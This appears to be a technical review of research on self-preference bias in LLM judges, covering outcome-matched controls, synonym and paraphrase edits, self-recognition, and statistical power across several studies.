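Only 10 points of this judge's 67% harmful rate depend on the answer being its own, because its rate for other models' wrong answers is 57%. Across the five questions, the differences between the two rates have a standard deviation of 0.106, so the standard error is 0.106 / √5 = 0.047 and t = 2.11. With five questions, t has to exceed 2.13 to be significant at the 5% level, so the 10 points could be chance. Twenty questions with the same average and spread would give a t of about 4.2, well past the threshold.

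### Four earlier studies, rerun

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies and applied the test to the resulting 37,448 comparisons by 16 judges. They took the maths problems, MMLU questions and programming exercises from the 2025 study of harmful self-preference. They took the everyday instructions, TruthfulQA questions and translations from the study that introduced the DBG score, along with its released answers and gold verdicts. They also repeated Panickssery and colleagues' work on news summaries, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for the reference verdicts, and Mahbub and Feng's work on the reading test QuALITY.

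Their results table has 54 rows, one for each judge on each task. The rows divide as follows:

| Task | Rows | Significant surplus | Positive but not significant | Zero or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| MMLU | 11 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Programming | 11 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Everyday instructions (AlpacaEval) | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
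| Reading comprehension (QuALITY) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 54 | 28 | 5 | 21 |

If no judge were biased, 54 tests at the 5% level would produce about three significant results by chance. Twenty-eight were significant, so some judges seem to favour their own wrong answers. But most of the surpluses are far smaller than the harmful rates, and on average 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared.

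This figure measures how much the effect shrinks, although the summary for general readers on the conference website, also by Roytburg and colleagues, describes it as the share of reported instances that show no true self-preference. The share of rows that lose significance is much lower, at about half. Later papers cite one number or the other. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, cite the study as attributing almost 90% of self-preference to judges' uncertainty. They consider their own test with pre-written story constraints further evidence that the effect may be largely an artefact of measurement. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, cites the study as showing that only about half of the reported cases survive.

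The percentage reduction also understates how much bias remains. A judge that votes for other models' wrong answers more often than its own counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which offsets a judge with a real surplus in the average. On maths the average reduction was 98.8%, although Qwen2.5-72B kept a surplus of 20 points. We should also expect a large reduction even from a biased judge. If a judge votes for its own wrong answers 60% of the time and for other models' 50% of the time, it has a bias of 10 points, yet the control removes 83% of its harmful rate.

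The surplus in percentage points is more informative. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%, a surplus of 19.3 points over the roughly 42.7% it gave outcome-matched answers. For Llama-3.3-70B, the average was 65.4%, a surplus of 23.3 points over roughly 42.1%. Both judges were therefore about one and a half times as likely to endorse a wrong answer when it was their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* uses a similar ratio as its main measure, dividing a judge's rate of overrating itself by its average rate of overrating unrelated models.

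On QuALITY, the three judges had similar harmful rates, between 30% and 35%, but their results differed after the control was applied. Llama-4-Scout had a surplus of 6.5 points, while Llama-3.1-8B had −7.6 and Qwen2.5-7B had −6.5, so the last two supported their own wrong answers less than they supported other models' wrong answers. Each judge's surplus had the same sign against all four of its competitors.

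The control also changes which judges look worst. On the programming exercises, Qwen2.5-3B had the highest harmful rate of the eleven judges, 50.1%, but its surplus was −0.4 points. Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lower harmful rates, 25.8%, but the largest surplus, 10.3 points. A developer comparing the two by harmful rate alone would have chosen Qwen2.5-72B, even though it favoured its own answers more. Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was probably guessing on everyday instructions, supported other models' losing answers almost exactly as much as its own.

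Larger models still tend to show more self-preference after the correction, most clearly on MMLU. The surplus of the Qwen2.5 judges there rose at every step in size:

| Judge | Harmful rate on MMLU | Surplus (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | +17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | +19.3 |

Guessing by weak judges explains much of the harmful rate, but it can't explain why the strongest judges keep the largest surpluses. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the MMLU result may come from persuasive styles that models learn late in training and then use in their answers.

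### How unsure the judges were

If judges vote for their own wrong answers because they are confused, they should be just as confused when the wrong answer belongs to someone else. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a judge that votes for an answer with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when the judge is evenly split, about 0.47 when it gives one answer a probability of 0.9, and 0 when it is certain. On questions the judges had failed, their average entropy when the pair included their own answer correlated at 0.85 with their average entropy when an outcome-matched answer replaced it. In 41 of 56 experiments, the judge was less certain on the questions it had failed than on those it had answered well. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that favouritism is unlikely to be the source of the uncertainty.

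This supports the idea that failed questions are hard to judge, but it is weak evidence against favouritism, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge prefers. Entropy is 0.88 whether a judge votes for an answer with probability 0.7 or 0.3, so a judge could favour its own answer and reject another model's with the same entropy. The gap in entropy between failed and well-answered questions also correlated at only 0.25 with the rate of harmful votes, so some judges must vote confidently for their own wrong answers.

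### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting the judge reason step by step before it votes is a natural way to reduce confusion. The 2025 study of harmful self-preference reported that this lowered the harmful rate. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test on five judges, adding their control. The table shows each judge's surplus in points, without reasoning and then with it.

| Judge | Maths | MMLU | Programming |
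|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | +0.3 → −12.2 | +1.0 → +0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.8 → +4.4 | +23.3 → +9.7 | +9.0 → +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +9.4 → +18.9 | +10.3 → −4.8 | +6.6 → +0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 → +18.4 | +12.9 → +10.3 | +6.9 → +2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +12.4 → +8.3 | +17.1 → +10.3 | +0.5 → +2.3 |

The surplus fell in 11 of the 15 cases and rose in the other four, three of them on maths. The largest rise was for Qwen2.5-14B on maths, from slightly below zero to 18.4 points. A judge that reasons through a maths problem may repeat its original mistake and so conclude that its own answer is correct.

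With reasoning, the harmful rate on MMLU rose for four of the five judges, but the surplus fell for all five. Roytburg and colleagues call the findings inconsistent and write that self-preference on MMLU rose overall, which is true of the harmful rate but not of the surplus. Reasoning seems to have made these judges more willing to accept wrong answers from anyone, and less partial to their own. This comparison is rough because the runs with reasoning contain many more failed comparisons. Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has 102 failed comparisons on maths with reasoning and 24 without, so part of any change may come from the different samples.

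### Are the matched answers equally bad?

The control works only if the outcome-matched answers are as bad as the judge's own losing answers. Losing to the same competitor is a coarse measure of this. For example, an answer key marks a maths solution as wrong whether it contains a single slip in the last line or is nonsense.

Roytburg and colleagues checked the match by comparing each judge's overall win rate with the win rates of the models that supplied its outcome-matched answers, weighting each model by the number of answers it contributed. The two correlated at 0.85 and were close to equal, because a model much stronger than the judge seldom fails the same questions and so supplies few answers. The check shows that the models are similar in ability on average, but not that any particular pair of wrong answers is equally bad.

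A stricter version keeps only the outcome-matched answers that reach the same wrong conclusion as the judge's own. A judge that repeats its mistake of choosing B will prefer an answer of B to one of C, whoever wrote them. But if both answers are B, that mistake can't explain why it prefers its own. A second variant uses only the two models whose overall accuracy is closest to the judge's.

Three of the eleven judges kept a positive surplus under every method. The figures below are averages over maths, MMLU and programming, in points, with standard errors after the ± sign.

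| Judge | All outcome-matched answers | Same wrong conclusion | Two models closest in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.4 ± 1.8 | +13.5 ± 2.3 | +2.1 ± 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +11.6 ± 1.7 | +11.8 ± 2.4 | +3.9 ± 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +12.8 ± 1.7 | +7.9 ± 2.5 | +7.9 ± 3.8 |

All three judges still favour their own answers when the other model makes the same mistake, so agreement with the conclusion can't be the whole explanation. The reasoning or the wording must also play a part. But the size of the surplus depends on the method, and with the two closest models only Qwen2.5-72B stays more than two standard errors above zero. For four of the other judges, the surplus changed sign between methods, mostly with values near zero, and for the remaining four it was negative throughout. Roytburg and colleagues describe the three methods as consistent, which is true of the general direction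 but not of the size of an individual judge's bias.

Matching is harder on tasks without an answer key, so GPT-4's negative surplus on news summaries (−17.8 points on one set of articles and −22.8 on the other) is poor evidence against the original finding of Panickssery and colleagues. The outcome-matched summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models. On the first set, GPT-4 gave those summaries about 67%, even though GPT-5.2 had rated every one of them worse than the competitor's. GPT-4 may undervalue its own summaries, but it is at least as likely that the newer models' summaries lost narrowly while GPT-4's lost clearly, in which case GPT-4 was right to prefer them.

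### Answers from related models

The control can also hide real favouritism. If a judge overrates its own answers by 20 points and a related model's answers by 8, the subtraction leaves only 12. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues removed outcome-matched answers written by models from the judge's own developer, and the average difference moved by only about 0.3 points.

That check covers only related models from the same developer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also leaves same-family models out of its comparison group, but warns that most models are probably related to some degree, because developers train them on similar data or on one another's outputs. *Who Judges Matters* cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them, regardless of who made them. The surplus is therefore best read as a judge's preference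 for its own answers over those of fairly similar models. If the judge favours a style that most language models share, the subtraction removes that favouritism along with the mistakes.

### What 20 to 50 questions can support

The judges with the largest surpluses also have the fewest failed questions. Qwen2.5-72B has 20 failed questions on maths, 45 on programming and 50 on MMLU. Its surplus of 20.0 points on maths has a p-value of 0.00037, which implies a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% interval from roughly 10 to 30. Twenty questions are enough to show that this judge has a surplus, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three.

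Small samples are much less useful for ruling out favouritism. Ansari and colleagues calculated that a study needs about 119 pairs for a 90% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations. By the same calculation, the smallest difference a study can reliably detect is about 0.47 standard deviations with 50 pairs and about 0.76 with 20. For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, 0.76 standard deviations is about 17 points, so a bias of 10 points could easily have gone undetected.

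Whether a result is significant can therefore depend more on the sample than on the judge. Qwen2.5-7B had a surplus of 9.4 points on maths, which narrowly missed significance (29 questions, p = 0.051). Llama-3.1-8B had a surplus of 1.0 point on programming, which was significant with 107 questions, although Qwen2.5-7B may well be the more biased judge.

The average also depends on how much weight each competitor gets. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, the surplus ranged from −2.2 points against one competitor to +24.5 against another, and the unweighted average over all seven competitors was about 12, roughly half the 23.3 in the main results. For Qwen2.5-72B on the same questions, the surplus was positive against all seven, and the unweighted average was 19.9, close to the main figure of 19.3. The evidence of favouritism is therefore firmer for Qwen, although its surplus in the main results is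 smaller than Llama's.

Thousands of comparisons can give false confidence if they involve only a few models. Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. Each model judged descriptions by all five, so Żatuchin could estimate how much more often a model chose its own text than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general tendency to choose machine-written prose. The excess was 1.9 points. When Żatuchin treated all 21,828 choices as independent, the effect looked highly significant. A test that treated each combination of writer and judge as a single observation gave a p-value of 0.14, because results varied between combinations far more than random variation in individual choices would explain.

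The t-test of Roytburg and colleagues also treats each comparison as a separate data point, so its smallest p-values probably overstate how well a result would carry over to other competitors. In Żatuchin's simulations, a study with five models and 200 choices per combination has a 66% chance of detecting a true excess of 5 points. Increasing the choices to 3,000 per combination raises that chance to 85%, while using ten models with 200 choices raises it to 92%.

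## Rewording the judge's own answer

If a judge favours its own answers because of their wording, changing the wording should weaken the favouritism even when the content stays the same. Mahbub and Feng (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) tested this by replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and the judges then voted for their own wrong answers less often. The cause of the drop is less certain, because an edit can change a verdict for reasons unrelated to who wrote the text.

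### The two-word edit

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading test based on stories and magazine articles of about 4,200 words each. Every question has four options. Mahbub and Feng gave 2,086 questions to five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3. Each model chose an option and wrote a short reason for its choice.

Feng (2025) gives an example from the science-fiction story "The Starbusters" in *Self-Preference Undermines LM Evaluation*, a set of slides on this work. The question is "How was the ship able to navigate through the alien cosmos?" One model answers that the crew calculated the route and adds that this is "evidenced by Bayne's astrogation and the crew's efforts to plot a course". The other model answers that the crew sighted alien stars. Both answers sound plausible to anyone who hasn't read the story.

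The test then has five steps:

1. For every pair of models, keep only the questions that exactly one of the two answered correctly.
2. Show the judge the passage, the question and both answers, and ask which answer is correct. Ask again in the opposite order, and drop the pair if the verdict changes.
3. Select the pairs in which the judge's own answer is the wrong one.
4. Have another model, Llama-3.3-70B, replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. Leave the chosen option and the competitor's answer alone.
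5. Ask the judge again and compare its accuracy before and after the edit.

On the pairs selected in step 3, accuracy is 100% minus the harmful rate, so a judge that is right 30% of the time votes for its own wrong answer the other 70%. Before any edit, DeepSeek-V3 was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall, but less accurate than both Llama 4 models on these pairs.

In the "Starbusters" answer, an editor might change "evidenced" to "shown" and "efforts" to "attempts". Mahbub and Feng wanted to replace content words that did not also appear in the question, so that the answer would stay just as relevant. Read literally, their printed prompt excludes those words, because the instruction is to pick words that are "not stop words or words that are not present in the question". But they read the results and report that they could not tell an edited answer from its original, even side by side.

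The editor, Llama-3.3-70B, was chosen from outside the pool of judges to avoid a bias against any of them. But it is related to three of the five judges, and its synonyms may look more natural to those three than to Qwen or DeepSeek.

### The idea behind it

The reasoning comes from DetectGPT, a method that Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023 for detecting machine-written text. To check whether a model wrote a text x, DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies x′ and compares the probabilities that the model gives them:

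d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x′)

A large d suggests that the model wrote the text. A model mostly picks words to which it assigns high probability, so nearly any substitution lowers the text's probability. Another writer's text will include some words to which the model assigns low probability. Replacing those can raise the text's probability as easily as lower it, so the changes partly cancel.

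Suppose a judge gives its own answer a log probability of −60, and the altered copies average −66. Then d is 6, so the copies are typically about 400 times less probable than the original. If a competitor's answer has a log probability of −90 and its altered copies average −92, d is only 2, a factor of about 7.

Mahbub and Feng inferred that a judge's recognition of its own text might be just as sensitive to small edits. This is an analogy, since they did not report how much their edits changed an answer's probability or whether the verdicts followed that change. DetectGPT also averages over many edited copies because the effect of a single edit is noisy, while a judge is given only one edited answer.

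There is some newer evidence that edits to a model's own text disturb its predictions. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, had 19 open-weight models answer simple questions and replaced every "the" in their output, as they wrote it, with a random word such as "canoe". Over the next eight tokens, average surprisal (the negative log of the probability a model gives to each token) rose in all 19 models, by 0.06 to 0.54. The models pointed out the odd word in only 1% to 46% of replies, and those with the largest rise were not the ones that mentioned it most. So a model's predictions can shift without its output showing it. But a random word is a much cruder change than a synonym, and Cetoli did not make the same substitutions in other authors' text, the comparison DetectGPT's idea depends on.

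### Results for nine judges

All five main judges became more accurate on pairs where their own answer was wrong, and the change in preference was statistically significant (paired t-test, p < 0.01). Mahbub and Feng then added four judges from other developers and compared their answers with those of the original five. They also asked each judge, in a separate prompt, which of the two answers it had written.

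| Judge | Accuracy when own answer is wrong: original | After two synonyms | Change (points) | Self-recognition: original | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.78% | 33.52% | +6.74 | 8.28% | 7.11% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% | 32.18% | +3.34 | 66.99% | 65.89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.28% | 31.43% | +3.15 | 76.23% | 72.94% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% | 63.94% | +3.38 | 46.17% | 42.84% |

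These gains are modest. Mistral-Small voted for its own wrong answer in 73% of the pairs before the edit and 66% after it, so about 90% of its harmful votes remained. For Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-20B, about 95% remained.

Some of the gain may also come from dropping inconsistent verdicts. Suppose the judge's own answer is wrong in 100 pairs. The judge votes for its own answer in 60, for the competitor's in 30, and changes its verdict with the order in 10. Once those 10 are dropped, its accuracy is 30 out of 90, or 33%. If the edit makes 10 of the 60 wrong votes inconsistent and changes nothing else, accuracy rises to 30 out of 80, or 38%, although the judge hasn't picked any more correct answers. This would still be an improvement of a kind, because the judge no longer consistently picks the wrong answer in those 10 pairs. Anyone repeating the experiment should report the number of inconsistent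 verdicts before and after the edit, or average the probabilities from the two orders and keep every pair.

### Did the judges stop recognising their text?

Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop to weaker self-recognition. Their main evidence comes from 6,669 comparisons in which the judge's own answer was wrong. In these, the correlation between claiming an answer as its own and voting for that answer was 0.63. If the judge's claims and votes were each split evenly between the two answers, this would mean that they matched about 82% of the time. Self-recognition also fell after the edit among the five main judges, most of all for the stronger models.

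*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports a similar association on programming tasks. When judges recognised an output as their own, they overrated it 1.88 times as often as they overrated outputs from unrelated models. The ratio was lower for outputs they did not recognise.

But the correlation could just as well arise because judges say they wrote the answers they already prefer. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) describes a "quality heuristic", in which models tend to claim text that they rate highly. The reading test allows an even simpler explanation. The two answers always choose different options, so a judge that still believes the crew calculated the route can conclude that it wrote the answer that says so, even if it cannot recognise its own prose.

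The four added judges fit the recognition account poorly. Mistral-Small identified its own answers only 8% of the time, yet it had the highest harmful rate of the four and the largest accuracy gain from the edit. Its accuracy rose by 6.7 points while its recognition fell by 1.2. GPT-OSS-20B's recognition fell nearly three times as far, but its accuracy rose less than half as much. Four judges are too few to settle the question. Mistral-Small's 8% is also far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it may have been replying inconsistently or attributing the answers it preferred to another model. Still, if losing recognition were the main cause of the gains, we would expect larger gains where recognition fell further.

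### Checking that the edit did no damage

A clumsy synonym could make an answer worse, and a judge would then be right to vote for it less often. Mahbub and Feng checked for this by reading the edits and in three other ways.

Thirty people hired through the freelance platform Upwork compared original and edited answers without knowing which was which. Five of them judged each of 500 examples, drawn from five models, for a total of 2,500 comparisons. A binomial test, which checks whether a split differs from 50–50, found no difference in quality. The margin of error on a 50–50 split is about 2 percentage points if all the comparisons are independent, and up to about 4 if people who judged the same example tended to agree. The check therefore rules out serious damage, but it could have missed a slight loss of fluency.

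Ratings from OpenAI's o3, used as a stand-in for a human rater, also showed that rewording had very little effect on quality. This check is weaker than the human one because o3 is itself an LLM judge and may share other LLM judges' preferences.

In the most informative check, each judge evaluated pairs written by two other models, before and after the same edits. If the synonyms had made the answers worse, the verdicts of these outside judges should have shifted against them about as much as those of the judge that wrote them. But every judge's verdicts shifted significantly more when the edited answer was its own. Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edit worked mainly by reducing self-recognition.

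### Other ways to disguise an answer

Mahbub and Feng used the same comparison to evaluate other edits, including replacing four words instead of two, adding spelling errors, and using Tarot, a 2025 method by Loiseau and colleagues that trains a model to rewrite text to hide its author. For each edit, they divided the average change in preference when the judge evaluated its own answer by the average change when it evaluated other models' answers. They prefer edits with a high ratio because these mainly affect how the judge evaluates its own answers.

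The ratio of the change on a judge's own answers to the change on others' is lower for edits that simply spoil the text. Suppose one edit moves a judge by 6 points on its own answers and 2 on others', and a rougher one moves it by 12 and 8. The ratios are 3 and 1.5, although the difference is 4 points both times. The ratio becomes unstable when the change on others' answers is close to zero, as it should be for a harmless edit, so a tester should also report both changes and their difference. Feng concludes that some methods of disguise do not help, and that having the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer made harmful self-preference worse.

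Researchers can check more strictly that an edit has kept the content when the answer is a program. Mahbub and Feng took faulty solutions that Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B had written for Python exercises, and paired each with a correct solution from one of six other models. Qwen3-Coder-480B then rewrote the faulty code in a different style, for example by turning step-by-step instructions into a more declarative form, but left the comments unchanged. Mahbub and Feng discarded the 2% of rewritten programs whose output differed from the original's on any test case.

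The two Llama models then judged the pairs. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct solution over its own faulty one.

| Author of the correct solution | Llama-3.1-70B: original | Restyled | Llama-3.3-70B: original | Restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.2% | 18.2% | 14.3% | 35.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 25.7% | 35.3% | 22.7% | 54.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 37.2% | 39.0% | 50.0% |
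| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.3% | 42.9% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.2% | 22.2% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 14.3% | 22.2% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve comparisons (six authors for each of two judges) and fell in none, which is encouraging. But the samples are very small. Mahbub and Feng don't give their sizes, but a rise from 66.7% to 83.3% is what we would see if the judge went from four correct verdicts out of six to five. Likewise, the largest gain, from 22.7% to 54.5%, probably represents a rise from 5 to 12 correct verdicts out of 22.

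Self-recognition fell in seven of the twelve comparisons, stayed the same in three and rose in two. One of the rises was in the comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo that produced the largest gain in accuracy. In another comparison, Llama-3.3-70B never recognised its own code in either version, yet its accuracy still rose. A cleaner style may also have exposed mistakes that the original layout hid, even if both versions produced identical output. Mahbub and Feng could have tested for this with outside judges, but they report that control only for the reading questions.

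### What the edit costs when the judge was right

In practice nobody knows beforehand which of a judge's answers are wrong, so a tester who edits answers to reduce bias has to edit all of them. The edit may then also turn the judge away from its own correct answers. Mahbub and Feng applied the same two-word edit to those pairs and calculated the change in accuracy over all the pairs with exactly one correct answer:

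| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six of the nine judges improved, though three of those by half a point or less. Mahbub and Feng call the edit stable and say it preserves legitimate votes. They contrast it with steering vectors, a method that alters a model's internal activity and reversed about half of a judge's correct votes for itself. Their description of the edit is too favorable for DeepSeek-V3. By the answer key, DeepSeek-V3's answer was the better one in about 66% of its comparisons. Its accuracy rose on the other 34% but fell 2.80 points overall, so it must have fallen at least 4.2 points on the pairs where its answer was better. Mistral-Small's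 accuracy must also have fallen on such pairs, because it rose 6.7 points on the pairs where its answer was worse but fell slightly overall.

The arithmetic is the same for any judge. In an invented set of 1,000 pairs, the judge's own answer is wrong in 300 and right in 700. The edit raises its accuracy by 4 points on the 300 and lowers it by 3 points on the 700:

- 300 × 0.04 = 12 more correct verdicts
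- 700 × 0.03 = 21 fewer correct verdicts

The net result is 9 fewer correct verdicts, a loss of 0.9 points. With this mix, the gain on losing pairs would have to reach 7 points to break even.

An edit that only makes a judge less likely to choose its own answer, right or wrong, will therefore help models that are usually wrong and hurt models that are usually right. This fits the two ends of the table, where Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models at answering the questions, gained the most and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most. When a strong judge can't tell which answer is correct, favouring its own is a sensible guess because its answer is usually correct, so the edit removes some of that advantage along with the favouritism.

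Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the use. In a monitor for catching a model's own errors, some false alarms may be acceptable if fewer errors are missed. A developer who wants the most accurate verdicts overall would have done better to leave DeepSeek-V3's answers unedited.

### An undecided judge may react to any edit

The check with outside judges doesn't account for whether each judge had answered the question correctly. Mahbub and Feng looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong, so a judge evaluating itself had always failed the question, while an outside judge reading the same pair had often answered it correctly. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges tend to be less certain on questions they have failed, and when a judge is close to undecided, even a small influence can change its verdict.

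The curve σ, which turns a difference in quality into a probability, shows roughly how much this could matter. If an edit makes an answer look slightly worse to every judge, by 0.2 on the scale inside σ, a judge that had voted for the answer with a probability of 0.60 drops to 0.55, while one that had voted for it with a probability of 0.95 drops to 0.94. The first judge's probability falls about five times as far as the second's, although the edit made the answer look equally worse to both and neither judge is influenced by who wrote the text.

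Evidence from a related kind of judge suggests that this concern is real. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They changed features that should not affect a verdict, such as the order of the answers, and found that most of the changes mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure of. Rewording could also have large effects with no self-preference involved. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

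Lukassen and colleagues also account for verdicts that change even when the prompt doesn't. They send the original prompt twice, measure how often the verdict changes, and subtract that rate from the rate of change after the edit. If an edit changes 8 verdicts in 100 and repetition changes 3, the excess is 5. Mahbub and Feng set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from its replies, but models that run on a provider's servers can still vary slightly between requests. Repeating the original prompt would be an easy addition to their test.

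### Editing another model's wrong answer too

A stricter control would keep the same judge and question but also apply the edit to an outcome-matched answer, so that both comparisons are about equally hard. If the edit works by hiding authorship, the judge's own answer should lose more support than the other answer. If the judge is simply undecided, both should lose about the same amount.

This design is a difference of differences:

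author-specific shift = (own, before − own, after) − (matched, before − matched, after)

Each term is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the competitor's correct one. In an invented example:

| Wrong answer shown to the judge | Before the edit | After the edit | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's own | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Another model's | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Difference | | | 0.06 |

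The second row shows that 0.02 of the 0.08 drop is an ordinary reaction to edited text, which leaves 0.06 that is specific to the judge's own answer. Without this control, a tester would attribute the whole drop to authorship. If the other model's answer had also fallen to 0.52, the author-specific shift would be zero.

Both answers in the example start at 0.60, but real ones often start at different probabilities, and comparing the drops can then be misleading. Suppose the judge's own answer falls from 0.60 to 0.52 and the matched answer from 0.90 to 0.86. The drops are 0.08 and 0.04, which suggests an author-specific shift of 0.04. In log-odds, the scale inside σ, the judge's own answer fell by 0.33, slightly less than the matched answer's 0.38. A tester should either choose matched answers that start from a similar probability or subtract in log-odds. The edits must also be equally strong,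 which means using the same editor and the same number of words, and having people check both sets for damage.

The experiment would need about 186 questions for a 90% chance of detecting the author-specific shift, if the shift averages 0.06 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.25. This estimate uses the same calculation that Ansari and colleagues used for their clinical study. Roytburg and colleagues' rerun of the reading test contains more than 2,100 failed comparisons for each of its three judges, which should cover more than enough questions even though many of the comparisons share one.

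No one appears to have published such a test. Roytburg and colleagues have the matched answers for the reading questions but report no separate results for edited ones, and Mahbub and Feng say they have not explored editing both answers in a pair. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that offer emotional companionship, uses a difference of differences to measure whether a judge favours its own developer's systems, but it edits no answers. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), a study of how to identify machine-written text, shows why editing both sides can matter. The researchers first paraphrased only the machine-written texts. This alone made those texts differ from the human ones, so the researchers then paraphrased both, and their method became less accurate.

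No one appears to have repeated the two-word edit on models released in 2026 either, so the size of its effect on current judges is unknown. The closest evidence comes from Chae and colleagues, who tested ten judges, most of them released that year. The judges compared selections from a fixed set of pre-written story constraints, so a model's selections contained none of its own wording. With authorship hidden, and after controls for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the judges no longer significantly favoured their own selections. We would expect this result if self-preference depends on wording, but also if these judges had no self-preference to begin with. Testing the same judges on answers in their own words, with and without synonyms swapped in, would distinguish the two explanations.

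## Rewording the competitor's answer and exchanging the reasoning

Mahbub and Feng found that a judge favoured its own answer more strongly after paraphrasing the competitor's answer so that both read like its own writing. This is surprising if replacing two words in the judge's own answer weakens its favouritism, because removing the difference in style altogether should then weaken it further.

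### The judge as paraphraser

The test uses the same reading questions as the synonym edit and again pairs a wrong answer from the judge with a right one from the competitor. The judge first rewrites the competitor's answer, under instructions to keep its meaning, and then compares the result with its own unchanged answer. In one published example, Llama-4-Scout rewrites an answer by Qwen2.5 about a village chief called Rhn.

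In the "Starbusters" question in Feng's slides, one model introduces its evidence with "as evidenced by" and the other with "the text mentions". In an invented example, the first model might paraphrase the second model's answer as "The ship navigated by alien stars, as evidenced by the crew's sightings." This paraphrase keeps the chosen option and the argument but removes the competitor's typical phrase.

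When the competitor's answer was paraphrased, the judges identified their own answers more often and voted more often for their own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng had expected the judges to have more trouble picking out their own answers, and so to favour them less. DeepSeek-V3's harmful self-preference fell when an editor swapped two words in its own answer, but rose when the editor paraphrased the competitor's.

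### Shared belief

Mahbub and Feng conclude that a judge can favour an answer for its style or because of what they call shared belief, meaning that the judge agrees with the answer's conclusion. Paraphrasing removes the difference in style but not the difference in conclusion, so the judge can still choose the answer it agrees with and identify it as its own.

This explains why favouritism persists after the paraphrase, but not why it increases. Suppose the judge's log-odds of voting for its own answer are the sum of *a*, its preference for its own option, and *s*, the effect of its own style.

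probability of a vote for its own answer = σ(*a* + *s*)

If *a* is 1.0 and *s* is 0.4, the judge votes for its own answer with a probability of 0.80. Once both answers are in the judge's style, *s* no longer has an effect. Only belief (*a*) still influences the vote, and the probability falls to 0.73.

For the rate to rise, something else must have changed. The judge might rely more on the conclusion when the answers no longer differ in style, but in this example *a* would have to grow from 1.0 to more than 1.4. Or *s* might already have been negative because the judge preferred the competitor's way of writing. That is plausible for the weaker judges, which often preferred other models' reasoning to their own, but less plausible for DeepSeek-V3.

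### Did the paraphrase weaken the competitor's answer?

A simpler explanation is that the paraphrase made the competitor's answer worse. In the synonym test, a separate model changed two words, whereas here the judge rewrites a whole argument for an option it rejected when it answered the question itself. It may leave out a detail or add doubt. For example, "The crew apparently used alien stars" keeps the option but loses the reference to the text and much of the certainty. A small judge such as Llama-3.1-8B may also write less clearly than the stronger model whose answer it paraphrases.

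The rise in self-recognition doesn't rule this out, because models tend to identify the better text as their own. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, researchers showed models two texts and asked which one they had written, then used a nearly identical prompt to ask which was better. The models that preferred their own text most often also identified it most often. Across the four kinds of text tested, preference accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in recognition. When the other text came from a stronger writer, recognition accuracy could fall below chance. A paraphrase that damaged the competitor's answer would therefore make a judge prefer its own answer and identify it as its own more often, which is the pattern Mahbub and Feng found.

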